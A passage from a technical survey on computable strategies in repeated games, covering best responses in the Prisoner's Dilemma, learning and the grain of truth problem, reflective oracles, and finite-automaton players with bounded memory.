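Fortnow and Whang's strongest result for the Prisoner's Dilemma removes two features that might make Examiner seem unfair. Examiner never stops punishing, so its opponent can't recover from one early mistake, and the theorem about Examiner doesn't limit how much computation Column needs. In the stronger result, Column's strategy runs in polynomial time and punishes only for limited periods.

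Column plays in phases, and phase m lasts 2^m rounds, about as long as all earlier phases together. Each number m encodes a program i, a counter j and a number of steps k. The pair (i, j) identifies one earlier round. Column defects throughout phase m if program i, given the history before that round, returns the action Row took in that round after exactly k steps of computation. Otherwise Column cooperates throughout the phase.

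If Row plays by program i, then for every j there is some k that makes Column defect for a whole phase. Row earns at most 0 per round in that phase and at most 3 per round before it, so its average at the end of the phase is at most about 1.5. This happens for infinitely many phases, so Row's score is at most 1.5. A strategy that did the opposite of program i in each of these rounds would never be punished, and would average 3 by defecting in nearly all the others. No program can play this strategy, because it requires knowing which programs halt. The gap of 1.5 isn't due to early mistakes, because those trigger only finitely many punishments.

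### What an approximate response recovers

Real players usually care more about the near future. In a discounted game, each round counts δ times as much as the one before it, for some δ between 0 and 1. The total is scaled so that earning 2 in every round gives a score of 2.

Nachbar and Zame (1996) proved in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that some strategies a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play. This holds in many discounted repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They had asked whether Turing machines avoid a limit of finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Every strategy an automaton can play has a best response that another automaton can play, but finding it may take an algorithm that a Turing machine can run and no automaton can.

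Row can lose much less by ignoring later rounds in the discounted game than in the undiscounted one. Row's payoffs in any round differ by at most 4 points, so everything after round n can change Row's score by at most 4δ^n. If this is below 0.01, Row can try every sequence of n actions against Column's program, choose the one with the highest score, and lose at most 0.01 compared with any strategy, computable or not. The same algorithm works against every opponent that always halts.

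| δ | Rounds that Row must consider | Sequences to try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| 0.99 | 597 | 5 × 10^179 |
| 0.999 | 5,989 | about 10^1803 |

Against Nachbar and Zame's strategies, a program cannot guarantee the highest possible payoff, but it can get as close as it likes. Row can calculate, to any accuracy, the most it could still earn after each of its two actions. If the amounts differ, a good enough approximation shows which action is better. The comparison never finishes only when the amounts are exactly equal, as in the example of the payoff b. Row can avoid this by choosing either action once the amounts look nearly equal, and it will lose almost nothing.

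The required number of rounds grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so each δ needs its own cut-off. Fortnow and Whang instead require one program to do nearly as well as possible for all δ close enough to 1, and their negative result for the Prisoner's Dilemma still holds under that requirement. Discounting makes a near-best response computable for a player that knows its δ, but judging by the table, finding one by trying every sequence is impractical when δ is close to 1.

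### Best responses that cost too much

In a game with a fixed number of rounds, a player can compute a best response to any program that always halts. The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* counts 2^(2^n − 1) strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma with n rounds, which is 2^1023 for ten rounds. But a player who has the code of a deterministic opponent needs only a sequence of actions, and ten rounds allow 1,024 of these. For longer games, the computation needed depends on what kind of machine the opponent is.

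Finite automata are the easy case. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that an algorithm can find a best-response automaton in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed. With one opponent, each of Row's actions determines the opponent's next state, so Row only has to find the reachable cycle of states with the highest average payoff. If Row has two actions, an opponent with 1,000 states allows 2,000 such moves, few enough for a computer to analyse easily. Gilboa found the problem difficult if the number of players can grow. For example, ten opponents with ten states each have 10^10 combinations of states.

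Row needs the opponent's code for this. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until Row has played a particular sequence of n − 1 actions, and then cooperates for as long as Row defects. A player who can read the automaton can play the sequence immediately. For a player who can only observe moves, some 21-state lock will stay closed for about a million rounds. In Matching Pennies, by contrast, a player needs only polynomially many rounds to start winning against any automaton, even without its code.

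Having the opponent's code isn't enough if the opponent is an ordinary program, even a fast one. In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen, Tang and Wang (2017) ask whether any strategy can earn at least a given total against a given program in n rounds. Since no algorithm can decide whether a program runs in polynomial time, they attach a clock to the program and stop it when its time is up. The question is then NP-complete for some polynomial time limits, meaning it is at least as hard as every other question in NP.

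The proof uses an opponent built from a logical formula with yes-or-no variables. The opponent reads Row's first actions as values for the variables. If these values make the formula true, it cooperates for the rest of the game, and otherwise it defects. Suppose the formula has 100 variables, the game has 1,000 rounds, and the opponent defects in the first 100. If Row's values make the formula true, Row loses at most 100 points at the start and then earns 2,700 by defecting. If they don't, Row earns at most 0. A program can quickly check any one choice of values, so predicting this opponent takes little computation. But there are about 10^30 choices, and if P differs from NP, as most complexity theorists believe, no method finds a successful choice in polynomial time for every formula.

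Finding a best response is harder still against a stronger opponent. If the opponent can instantly get answers to NP-complete questions, the problem moves up one level in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems by difficulty. Each further level of questions the opponent can answer instantly moves the problem up another level.

Chen and colleagues also study a model that limits the opponent's memory instead of its time. The opponent has N bits of memory and updates them after each of Row's actions. Deciding how much Row can earn is then PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This fits with Gilboa's result, because an opponent with N bits is an automaton with up to 2^N states. A hundred bits allow about 10^30 states, too many to search one by one.

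Playing a best response can also take more memory than the opponent uses. Chen and colleagues prove that no constant multiple of the opponent's size is always enough, unless two memory classes widely believed to be different are equal. Their opponent runs a computation with free choices, uses Row's actions to make those choices, and cooperates only if the computation succeeds. Row may need more memory because it has to find choices that work, whereas the opponent only carries them out.

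If both players have limited computation, a pair of strategies can be stable even though a better reply exists, because neither player can compute it. Chen and colleagues construct such a pair for the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the first round, one player's strategy lets the other choose between an easy continuation and a more profitable one that requires solving hard problems. Under a tight time limit, no permitted program can profit from the hard continuation, so choosing the easy one is an equilibrium. Raising the limit by somewhat more than a logarithmic factor makes the hard continuation profitable and destroys the equilibrium.

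## Can players predict each other without contradiction?

A best response is clearly defined when the opponent follows a fixed program. But if both players choose by predicting each other, each must correctly predict a player who is also predicting. In Matching Pennies, where Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ, the players can't both correctly predict a definite action. If Column predicts that Row will show heads, Column shows tails. If Row correctly predicts this, Row also shows tails, so Column's prediction was wrong. More computing power doesn't help, because the contradiction doesn't depend on how the players reach their predictions.

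Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players forecast probabilities. If both players show heads half the time, both can forecast this correctly and neither can do better by changing strategy. This doesn't explain how players could arrive at the right probabilities, whether by learning from past moves or by analyzing each other's code.

### Learning from past moves

Suppose two players repeat a game forever and see all past moves, but not each other's programs. Each starts with a *prior belief*, which assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible strategies. After every round, the players update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, which shifts probability towards strategies that made the observed move likely. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and payoffs in later rounds count for less.

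Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who respond optimally to their beliefs learn to predict each other if those beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. Their forecasts of future play then approach the true probabilities. As Nachbar explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), play also comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, because each player responds optimally to a nearly correct forecast.

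Even a small weight on Column's true strategy limits how often Row can be surprised. Suppose Row gives probability 1/1,000 to that strategy, which doesn't randomise. The strategy was certain to produce the moves Column has made, so Row must have given the whole sequence of moves a probability of at least 1/1,000. Each time Row gives Column's actual next move a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the sequence falls by at least half. Ten such surprises would reduce it to 1/1,024 or less, which is below the 1/1,000 minimum. Row can therefore be surprised in this way at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

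The condition is hard to satisfy for both players at once. Column plays a best response to Column's beliefs, so Row's beliefs have to include that best response, and vice versa. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One strategy cooperates until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The others do the same, but also start defecting at a fixed round if the opponent hasn't defected by then. A player who believes that the opponent follows one of these strategies does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect. This best response is also in the class. Two such players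 either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response lies outside the class.

Including every possible strategy doesn't work either, because Nachbar points out that any forecasting rule fails against some opponent. In Matching Pennies, this opponent shows heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of at most 1/2, and tails otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 1/2. This is a version of the contrarian program, played against a forecaster who learns. If a program computes the forecasts as exact fractions, another program can play the contrarian strategy against it, so no such program can learn to predict all programs.

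### Predicting and optimising at the same time

Since no belief can cover every strategy, players have to concentrate on some smaller set. Nachbar asks whether they could use a set that doesn't already favour an equilibrium. He calls the strategies in it *conventional* and wants two things from it:

- **Prediction:** if both players follow conventional strategies, both learn to predict how play will continue.
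- **Optimisation:** each player has a conventional strategy that is a best response to that player's beliefs.

To avoid assuming equilibrium implicitly, he requires the set to be *neutral*. The set may not depend on the payoffs, must treat the players and their actions alike, and may not shrink when actions are added to the game. If it contains a strategy, it must also contain trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every conventional strategy that randomises, it must contain a non-random one that always picks an action the randomising strategy might have picked. The strategies that depend on at most the last ten rounds form a neutral set, and so do the strategies that some program can play.

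Nachbar proves that in Matching Pennies, no beliefs allow both players to predict and optimise with a neutral set, however patient they are. The same holds for rock-paper-scissors and for Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events. If the players are impatient enough, the result holds in every game where neither player has a strategy that does at least as well as all others whatever the opponent does. This version does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because very impatient players always do best by defecting.

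Suppose Row's best response in Matching Pennies is a conventional strategy s that doesn't randomise. By neutrality, Column has a conventional strategy that always shows the opposite of what s shows, so Row loses every round against it. If Row could learn to predict this, Row would expect to keep losing and would do better by tossing a coin, so s would not be a best response. If Row can't learn to predict it, the set of conventional strategies fails the prediction requirement. Randomising doesn't help Row, because a randomising strategy can be a best response only if all the non-random strategies it might produce are best responses too. A neutral set contains one of these, so the same argument applies.

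Nachbar illustrates the conflict with a set of three strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss in every round. Each player gives all three some probability. Either player could learn to predict any of them, but none is a best response, because a best response has to depend on what the opponent does. One best response is to pick a side in the first round and then base later choices on the opponent's first move. If both players start with heads, Row expects more heads and keeps showing heads, while Column expects more heads from Row, switches to tails, and wins every later round.

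Row has no reason to change. Column has now shown both heads and tails, and the coin toss is the only strategy on Row's list that can produce both. All of Row's moves are equally good against a coin toss. After a thousand consecutive tails, Row is still certain that Column is tossing a fair coin.

Nachbar concludes that open-mindedness about the opponent isn't enough to prevent such failures, though he doesn't claim that they must happen, or even that they are likely. To both predict and optimise, players need beliefs that fit each other to some extent before the first round. He also considers players who must submit their strategies to a referee as programs, much as in a program game, except that neither program reads the other. For impatient players, the conflict between predicting and optimising remains even if the programs may randomise and only have to come close to a best response after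 every history the player thinks possible.

### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) obtains a negative result without restricting the players' beliefs. It changes Matching Pennies so that the players compete for treats. Column buys Row an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, Row buys Column a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

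In the formal version, a random draw before the first round adds a small amount to each payoff. Both players know the distribution of the draws, but each sees only their own payoffs. They then play the same game forever and observe every move.

The argument is easiest for players who care only about the current round. If both forecasts are accurate, at least one player must randomise, because definite actions lead to the contradiction described above. But a rational player randomises only if both actions have the same expected payoff. Suppose Row gets 1.01 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 for a mismatch. Row is then indifferent only if the forecast probability that the opponent plays heads is exactly 200/401, or about 0.4988.

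Row's forecast for round 11 depends on the first ten rounds, which can go 4^10 (about a million) different ways, so Row's learning rule can produce at most that many forecasts. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability is zero that any of these forecasts leaves Row exactly indifferent between actions. The same is true in every other round, so neither player ever randomises, and someone's forecast is always badly wrong.

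Foster and Young credit this argument for short-sighted players to James Jordan. Their own theorem covers players who plan ahead and might use elaborate strategies to learn more about each other. If the range of possible payoffs is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict, and play doesn't approach a Nash equilibrium. This holds for all prior beliefs, all rules for learning from the observed moves and all discount factors below 1. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts falls to zero, which still allows occasional bad forecasts. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

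Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, so these players' beliefs almost never contain a grain of truth. Each player's strategy depends on payoffs from a continuous range, and the opponent's belief can't give positive probability to every strategy that might result.

Players who can't predict each other may still follow patterns that an observer can see. In *fictitious play*, each player forecasts the next move from how often the opponent has made each move, and plays a best response to that forecast. In Matching Pennies, both players' share of heads approaches one half, as in equilibrium, although neither player randomizes. Nachbar notes that in some larger games the moves cycle in ways that an outside analyst would easily see but the players miss, because each assumes that the other ignores the past.

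### An oracle that answers questions about itself

A player who has the opponent's code doesn't have to learn from experience. But if the opponent's program predicts the player, calculating the probabilities of its moves leads back to the regress in which each program runs the other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the regress with an idealised device that both programs can consult.

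A query to this device consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle, but it must return C or D with probability 1. The query asks, "Does M return C with probability greater than p?" An oracle is *reflective* if it answers every such query as follows:

| Probability that M returns C | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Always yes |
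| Less than p | Always no |
| Exactly p | Yes, no, or a random choice between them |

If a program repeats a query in the last row, the oracle makes a fresh random choice each time, independent of its earlier ones.

The definition also covers programs that might run forever. The oracle must answer yes if M returns C with probability greater than p, and no if M returns D with probability greater than 1 − p. For example, suppose M returns C with probability 0.5, returns D with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer yes for every p below 0.5 and no for every p above 0.7. From 0.5 to 0.7, Leike and colleagues let it answer either way.

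A contrarian program can ask the oracle about itself:

```
OracleContrarian():
    if oracle(OracleContrarian, 0.5) == yes:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then cooperates with probability 1 − q. There are three cases:

- If 1 − q is greater than 0.5, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q is 1 and the program never cooperates, which is a contradiction.
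- If 1 − q is less than 0.5, the oracle must always answer no. Then q is 0 and the program always cooperates, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly 0.5, the oracle may randomise. It answers yes half the time, and the program cooperates half the time.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin toss. If the contrarian asks about 0.9 instead, the same reasoning shows that it cooperates with probability 0.9 and the oracle answers yes with probability 0.1.

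Other programs can predict the contrarian by asking the oracle about one value of p after another. Each answer halves the range in which the probability of cooperation can lie, so ten questions narrow it to a width of about a thousandth. The search always ends because it never runs the contrarian. It finds the right probability, but not which action the contrarian will take on a given occasion.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

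The contrarian's query shows why the oracle must be able to randomise. The oracle answers yes with some probability q. If q is below 0.5, the contrarian cooperates more than half the time, so the correct value of q is 1. If q is above 0.5, the correct value is 0. Neither case is consistent, because q differs from its correct value. At q = 0.5 every value is allowed, including 0.5 itself, so the oracle can consistently answer yes half the time. If it had to give a definite answer there, no value of q would be consistent.

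A reflective oracle must be consistent on infinitely many queries at once. Fallenstein and colleagues represent all the oracle's answer probabilities and all the programs' output probabilities as one point in an infinite-dimensional space. For each point, they define the set of points that would be correct if the programs and the oracle behaved as the first point describes. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some point belongs to its own set. The theorem applies because none of these sets is empty, any mixture of two correct points is also correct, and the limit of correct points is correct. Such a fixed point describes a reflective oracle, but the proof gives no way to compute one.

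A more practical method works for a finite list of queries. Suppose the list has n queries, and each program in it consults the oracle at most B times, only about queries on the list. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the list into an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, or 70 players for ten queries with at most three consultations each. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives a consistent set of answers, so any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can compute a finite piece of a reflective oracle.

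### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

Players can use the oracle to choose a best response without running each other forever. First, rescale the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 4. Each player then uses two programs:

```
Compare():
    c = my payoff if I cooperate and the opponent runs its program
    d = my payoff if I defect and the opponent runs its program
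    return C with probability (c − d + 1) / 2, otherwise D

OraclePlayer():
    if oracle(Compare, 0.5) == yes:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

`Compare` returns C with probability above one half exactly when cooperating has the higher expected payoff. The player can therefore use the oracle's answer to choose the better action, and either answer is fine if both actions are equally good. `Compare` runs the opponent's program, but that program only queries the oracle once and then stops, so there is no infinite regress.

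If all players choose this way, each plays a best response to the others' true probabilities, so together they play a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are rational numbers, some reflective oracle leads the players to play it. In Matching Pennies, both players must therefore show heads half the time. Their randomness comes from the oracle, which can randomise because the two actions have the same expected payoff.

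Accurate mutual prediction isn't enough to produce cooperation, since these players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the new scale, defecting scores 1/4 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so `Compare` returns C with probability 3/8 and the oracle must answer no. DUPOC can do better against a copy of itself because the copy's action depends on DUPOC's. `Compare` instead holds the opponent's behaviour fixed when it evaluates each action, which philosophers call causal decision theory.

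### A class of strategies with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. They fixed one reflective oracle and took the class of all strategies that programs with access to it can play. This class contains every strategy that an ordinary program can play, since a program doesn't have to use the oracle.

Because programs can be numbered, a belief can give each strategy in this class some positive probability, for example by giving less weight to longer programs. Some programs may run forever on some histories and never choose an action. The oracle divides the missing probability between the actions. A program with access to the oracle can then compute the forecasts that follow from the belief.

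A player with access to the oracle can also play a best response by estimating the future payoff of each action and querying the oracle for which is higher. An ordinary program can fail to decide between nearly equal payoffs, but the oracle always returns an answer, and either answer is correct when the payoffs are equal. Each player's best response therefore belongs to the class that the other players' beliefs cover.

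This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class isn't neutral. In Matching Pennies, the best responses in the class use the oracle to randomise. Non-random strategies can also be best responses to the same beliefs, but programs with access to the oracle can't play them, so the class fails Nachbar's last condition.

Leike and colleagues presented convergence to equilibrium in known repeated games as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, who include two of the earlier paper's three authors, write that the earlier paper did not formulate or prove this result fully correctly. They supply the missing proof and no longer require the players to know how the others reason. They show that play almost surely comes arbitrarily close to that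 of an approximate Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young's theorem, which concerns payoffs drawn at random from an interval, doesn't apply because they assume that a program can compute the payoffs, and a number drawn that way is computable with probability zero.

Convergence can fail if the players don't know which game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Row repeats heads, heads, tails, while Column always plays heads. Row wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by always playing heads. But each player's prior gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from the routine leads to a payoff of zero forever. Neither player ever takes the risk, so neither finds out that this belief is false, even though both priors contain a grain of truth.

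*Thompson sampling* solves this problem by making players explore. From time to time, a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues show that if all players do this, the probability that each is within any given distance of a best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. Players learn only about situations they reach, so they may still respond badly in others.

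Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to players who predict their own behaviour and construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also presents a framework for learning among several agents, in which predictors are part of the world they predict and hold beliefs over all programs.

### What a limit-computable oracle offers

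No ordinary program can replace a reflective oracle. If one could, it would solve the Consistent Guessing Problem, which no program can solve, by checking whether a given program returns "yes" with probability above one half. Even a program that approximated the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3 would be enough, because rounding them would recover every answer that the definition forces. But a reflective oracle is less powerful than a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem if the program has to work with every such oracle.

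They also prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that some program keeps revising its answers and eventually settles on the right ones, but never signals that it has settled. Halting is also limit-computable. To decide whether a program p halts, another program can run p, report "doesn't halt" in the meantime, and change its report to "halts" if p stops. The report changes at most once and ends up correct, but no general method can tell whether a current "doesn't halt" is final.

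At stage k, the search for the oracle looks for a table that gives each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 1/2^k. It tests a table by running the program in each query for k steps and checking that no result contradicts the table. If the table passes, the search extends it to the next query with finer probabilities. If no extension passes, the search backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search revises each stage only finitely often.

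An agent could stop this search at any time and use the current table, but it wouldn't know how accurate the table was. The amount of computation also grows very quickly. At stage 10, each of ten queries has 1,025 possible values, which makes about 10^30 tables, and the test covers only ten steps of each program. Leike and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical, although programs can approximate them arbitrarily closely. By the rounding argument, no program can guarantee even modest accuracy for every query by a known time.

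Two agents that stop at different stages may also use different tables. Each would then predict its opponent as if both used the same table.

### Whose oracle?

The same difficulty arises with perfect oracles, because there are many of them. When two drivers want to choose the same side of the road, both choosing left and both choosing right are equilibria. Some reflective oracles lead to the first and others to the second. The drivers coordinate if they consult the same oracle. But if Row's oracle leads to left and Column's to right, they crash, even though each correctly predicts what a driver who shares their oracle would do.

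The choice of oracle therefore helps determine which equilibrium the players reach. Nachbar argued that players need partly coordinated beliefs before they start, and here the shared oracle provides the coordination. Wyeth and colleagues qualify their own result similarly, writing that equilibria arise naturally "insofar as it is natural" to give players a common oracle. The players' beliefs cover every strategy that a program can play with that oracle, but they leave out opponents that rely on an incompatible one.

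Limit-computability doesn't single out one oracle either. An oracle may answer queries about each of infinitely many non-halting programs in different ways, so there are more reflective oracles than programs. Most reflective oracles are therefore not even limit-computable. Players could agree on the one that Leike and colleagues' search produces, but the result can depend on how the search numbers the queries and which table it tries first. The players would have to settle those details in advance, much as two CliqueBots have to agree on every character of their code.

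## How do equilibria change when players are finite automata?

A reflective oracle gives players more computing power than any real machine has. Game theorists have also studied the opposite case, in which players have too little memory to carry out every strategy. They usually model such a player as a finite automaton, whose fixed number of states limits what it can remember. Each player picks one of the allowed machines before the first round of a repeated game. The machines react to each other's moves but can't read each other's code. Limiting memory can make cooperation possible where unlimited players would always defect. However, even a tiny payoff penalty for using memory undermines the threats that usually sustain cooperation.

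### Strategies as machines

Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, specifies a machine by its states, the state it starts in, the action it plays in each state, and a rule for moving between states. The next state depends only on the current state and the opponent's latest action. Two of the best-known strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma need two states each:

```
Tit-for-tat:             start → (C) ──D──→ (D)
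                                 (C) ←──C── (D)

Permanent retaliation:   start → (C) ──D──→ (D)
```

The letter in brackets is the action the machine plays in that state, and the letter on an arrow is the opponent's action that triggers the change of state. If no arrow applies, the machine stays in its current state. Permanent retaliation differs from tit-for-tat only in having no arrow back to cooperation.

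Some simple-looking strategies are impossible for a finite automaton to play. Rubinstein's example is to cooperate once and defect once, then cooperate once and defect twice, then cooperate once and defect three times, and so on. The runs of defection grow without limit, so any fixed number of states is eventually too few to count the defections in a run.

When two finite machines play each other, they eventually repeat themselves. A machine with two states and one with three have only six combinations of states, so some combination must recur by round 7. From then on, their moves repeat in a cycle, and each player's long-run average payoff is the average over that cycle.

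### What the number of states measures

Most of this literature measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest machine that plays it. According to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, this equals the number of different ways the strategy may have to continue. Permanent retaliation, for example, can continue in two ways, by cooperating until the opponent defects or by defecting forever. The state count therefore measures how much of the past a player has to remember.

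The number of states is a poor measure of how hard a player has to think. Counting to 100 takes 100 states, but a computer can store the count in seven bits, which have 128 possible values. The measure also ignores how complicated the rules for moving between states are. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls it naive for this reason, and sets aside the work of choosing a machine, although computing a best-response automaton is difficult when there are many opponents.

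The ranking of strategies also depends on the kind of machine. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) gives one player an automaton and the other a perceptron, a device that decides by comparing a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Each kind of machine can play some strategies that the other can't.

### Why a known last round removes cooperation

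Suppose two players without memory limits play the Prisoner's Dilemma for exactly 100 rounds. Both know the number of rounds, and each wants the highest total score. In the last round, defecting gains a point and nobody can retaliate, so both defect. Cooperating in round 99 therefore can't be rewarded in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

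A slightly different argument shows that every Nash equilibrium has this outcome. Suppose that some equilibrium includes cooperation. In the last round in which either player might cooperate, that player could instead defect and keep defecting until the end. This gains one point immediately and loses nothing later, because both players were going to defect in all the remaining rounds and a defector never gets less than 0. That player therefore has a reason to switch, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

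Neyman notes that people in experiments do achieve some cooperation in games with a known end. He proposed that limits on memory could explain this even if players maximise their own scores.

### Machines that can't count to the last round

Permanent retaliation is a useful opponent for seeing how such limits work. A player who always cooperates with it for 100 rounds gets 200. A player who defects gets 3 once and at most 0 per round afterwards:

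| First defection in round | States needed | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 98 | 197 |
| 99 | 99 | 199 |
| 100 | 100 | 201 |
| Never | 1 | 200 |

The player gains only by defecting in the last round, which requires a machine with 100 states. Until the player defects, the opponent cooperates in every round, so the player's machine always receives the same input. If the machine repeats a state during this time, it loops through the same cooperating states and never defects. It therefore needs a different cooperating state for each of the first 99 rounds and a defecting state for the last.

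A 99-state machine that defects must therefore do so by round 99, and it then gets at most 199. If each player is allowed between 2 and 99 states, two permanent-retaliation machines are in equilibrium and get 200 each. With a hundredth state, either player could get 201 by switching machines, so the equilibrium disappears. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, considers two tit-for-tat machines under the same kind of limit, and they are in equilibrium for the same reason.

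### Keeping larger machines busy

Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that players can cooperate in equilibrium even when their machines have enough states to count the rounds. Let T be the number of rounds and k any positive whole number. If T is large enough, and the limits on the number of states in each player's machine lie between the kth root of T and T^k, then some equilibrium gives both players an average payoff within 1/k of the cooperative payoff. With k = 3, for example, each machine may have up to T³ states, far more than it needs to count to T.

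The equilibrium works by giving the machines something else to remember. Rubinstein's 1998 book explains the idea with machines that can send a message along with each action. In the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,000 states per machine, it would work like this:

1. Each player secretly draws one of 998 possible messages, and the player's machine sends it in round 1.
2. From round 2 on, each machine cooperates and repeats the message it received.
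3. If the opponent fails to repeat the right message, the machine defects for the rest of the game.

This takes all 1,000 states: one for the first round, one for each message the opponent might send, and one for defecting. To defect in round 100 after some particular message, the machine would have to count the rounds while repeating that message, which takes 97 extra states. The player would have to free these by giving up the ability to repeat 97 other messages.

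Giving up the ability to repeat some messages in order to defect in the last round gains the player about 0.001 points on average and loses about 19. The opponent sends the chosen message with probability 1/998, and the last-round defection then gains one point. With probability 97/998, the opponent sends a message that the machine can no longer repeat, and the machine gets at most 5 points in total instead of 200.

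Neyman's own machines have no separate channel for messages, so they encode them in their opening moves. Ten moves are enough to distinguish 1,024 messages. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls this opening "a password to heaven". The players give up some points during the opening, but its share of the game shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

### How large the machines can be

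Later work raised the limits much further. Neyman describes a 1994 result by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis that requires a limit on only one of the two machines. That machine's number of states must be subexponential in T, meaning that its logarithm grows more slowly than T, as it does for a limit of 2^√T. The result covers outcomes in which both players take definite actions and each gets more than the opponent could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual cooperation meets this condition.

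Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) extends this to mixtures of outcomes. As the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs come to include approximately every pair of average payoffs that the players could jointly achieve with each getting at least 0. Again, only one player's machine has to be subexponential in size, and the other can be any size.

If both machines are large enough, they defect in every round, as players with no limit on states would. A machine is large enough if it has a separate state for every possible sequence of the opponent's past moves, because it can then play any strategy. This takes 2^T − 1 states for a game of T rounds, or about 10^30 for 100 rounds.

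These numbers are less extreme when measured in bits, since 2^100 states take only 100 bits of memory, one for each of the opponent's moves. The theorems therefore imply that cooperation can survive if one player's memory in bits grows more slowly than the length of the game. Any ordinary computer has far more than 100 bits, so the theorems give two ordinary programs no reason to cooperate in a 100-round game. For programs with a gigabyte of memory each, the limit would begin to matter only in games of several billion rounds.

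*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation achieved by exhausting a machine's memory is fragile and will collapse if there is noise. One misread move in the password would set off the punishment. In his 1998 book, Rubinstein instead doubts that people cooperate because they are too busy to count, and expects that they would cooperate even in short games with plenty of time to think. He suspects that people don't routinely reason backwards from the last round.

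### Players who pay for their states

A limit on size gives players no reason to choose a smaller machine over a larger one that is also allowed. Rubinstein's 1986 model has no such limit. The game goes on forever, and each player wants the highest long-run average payoff, but if two machines give the same average, the player chooses the one with fewer states. This treats running extra states as a burden too small to outweigh any gain in average payoff.

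Even this tiny penalty for extra states means that two permanent-retaliation machines are no longer in equilibrium. Both cooperate forever, so neither enters its defecting state. Row can delete that state and still get 2 per round with a one-state machine that always cooperates. But Column could then get 3 per round by always defecting. Two tit-for-tat machines aren't in equilibrium either, because they also never use their defecting states.

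The same reasoning applies to every equilibrium of this kind. If play never reaches some state, its owner can delete it without changing any move. Every state must therefore come up in actual play, so players can only threaten with states that they also use for something else. Two small machines show how a player can do this:

```
Show of force:    start → (D) ──D──→ (C)
                          (D) ←──D── (C)

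Take and give:            (D) ──C───→ (C)
                          (D) ←─C, D─ (C)
```

When two show-of-force machines play each other, both defect in round 1 and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 2. The defecting state is no longer idle, because each machine has to pass through it to start cooperating. Against this machine, a player who always defects alternates between 0 and 3 and averages 1.5, while a player who always cooperates gets −1 every round because the machine never leaves its defecting state. These are the only one-state strategies, so neither player can switch to a smaller machine without earning less.

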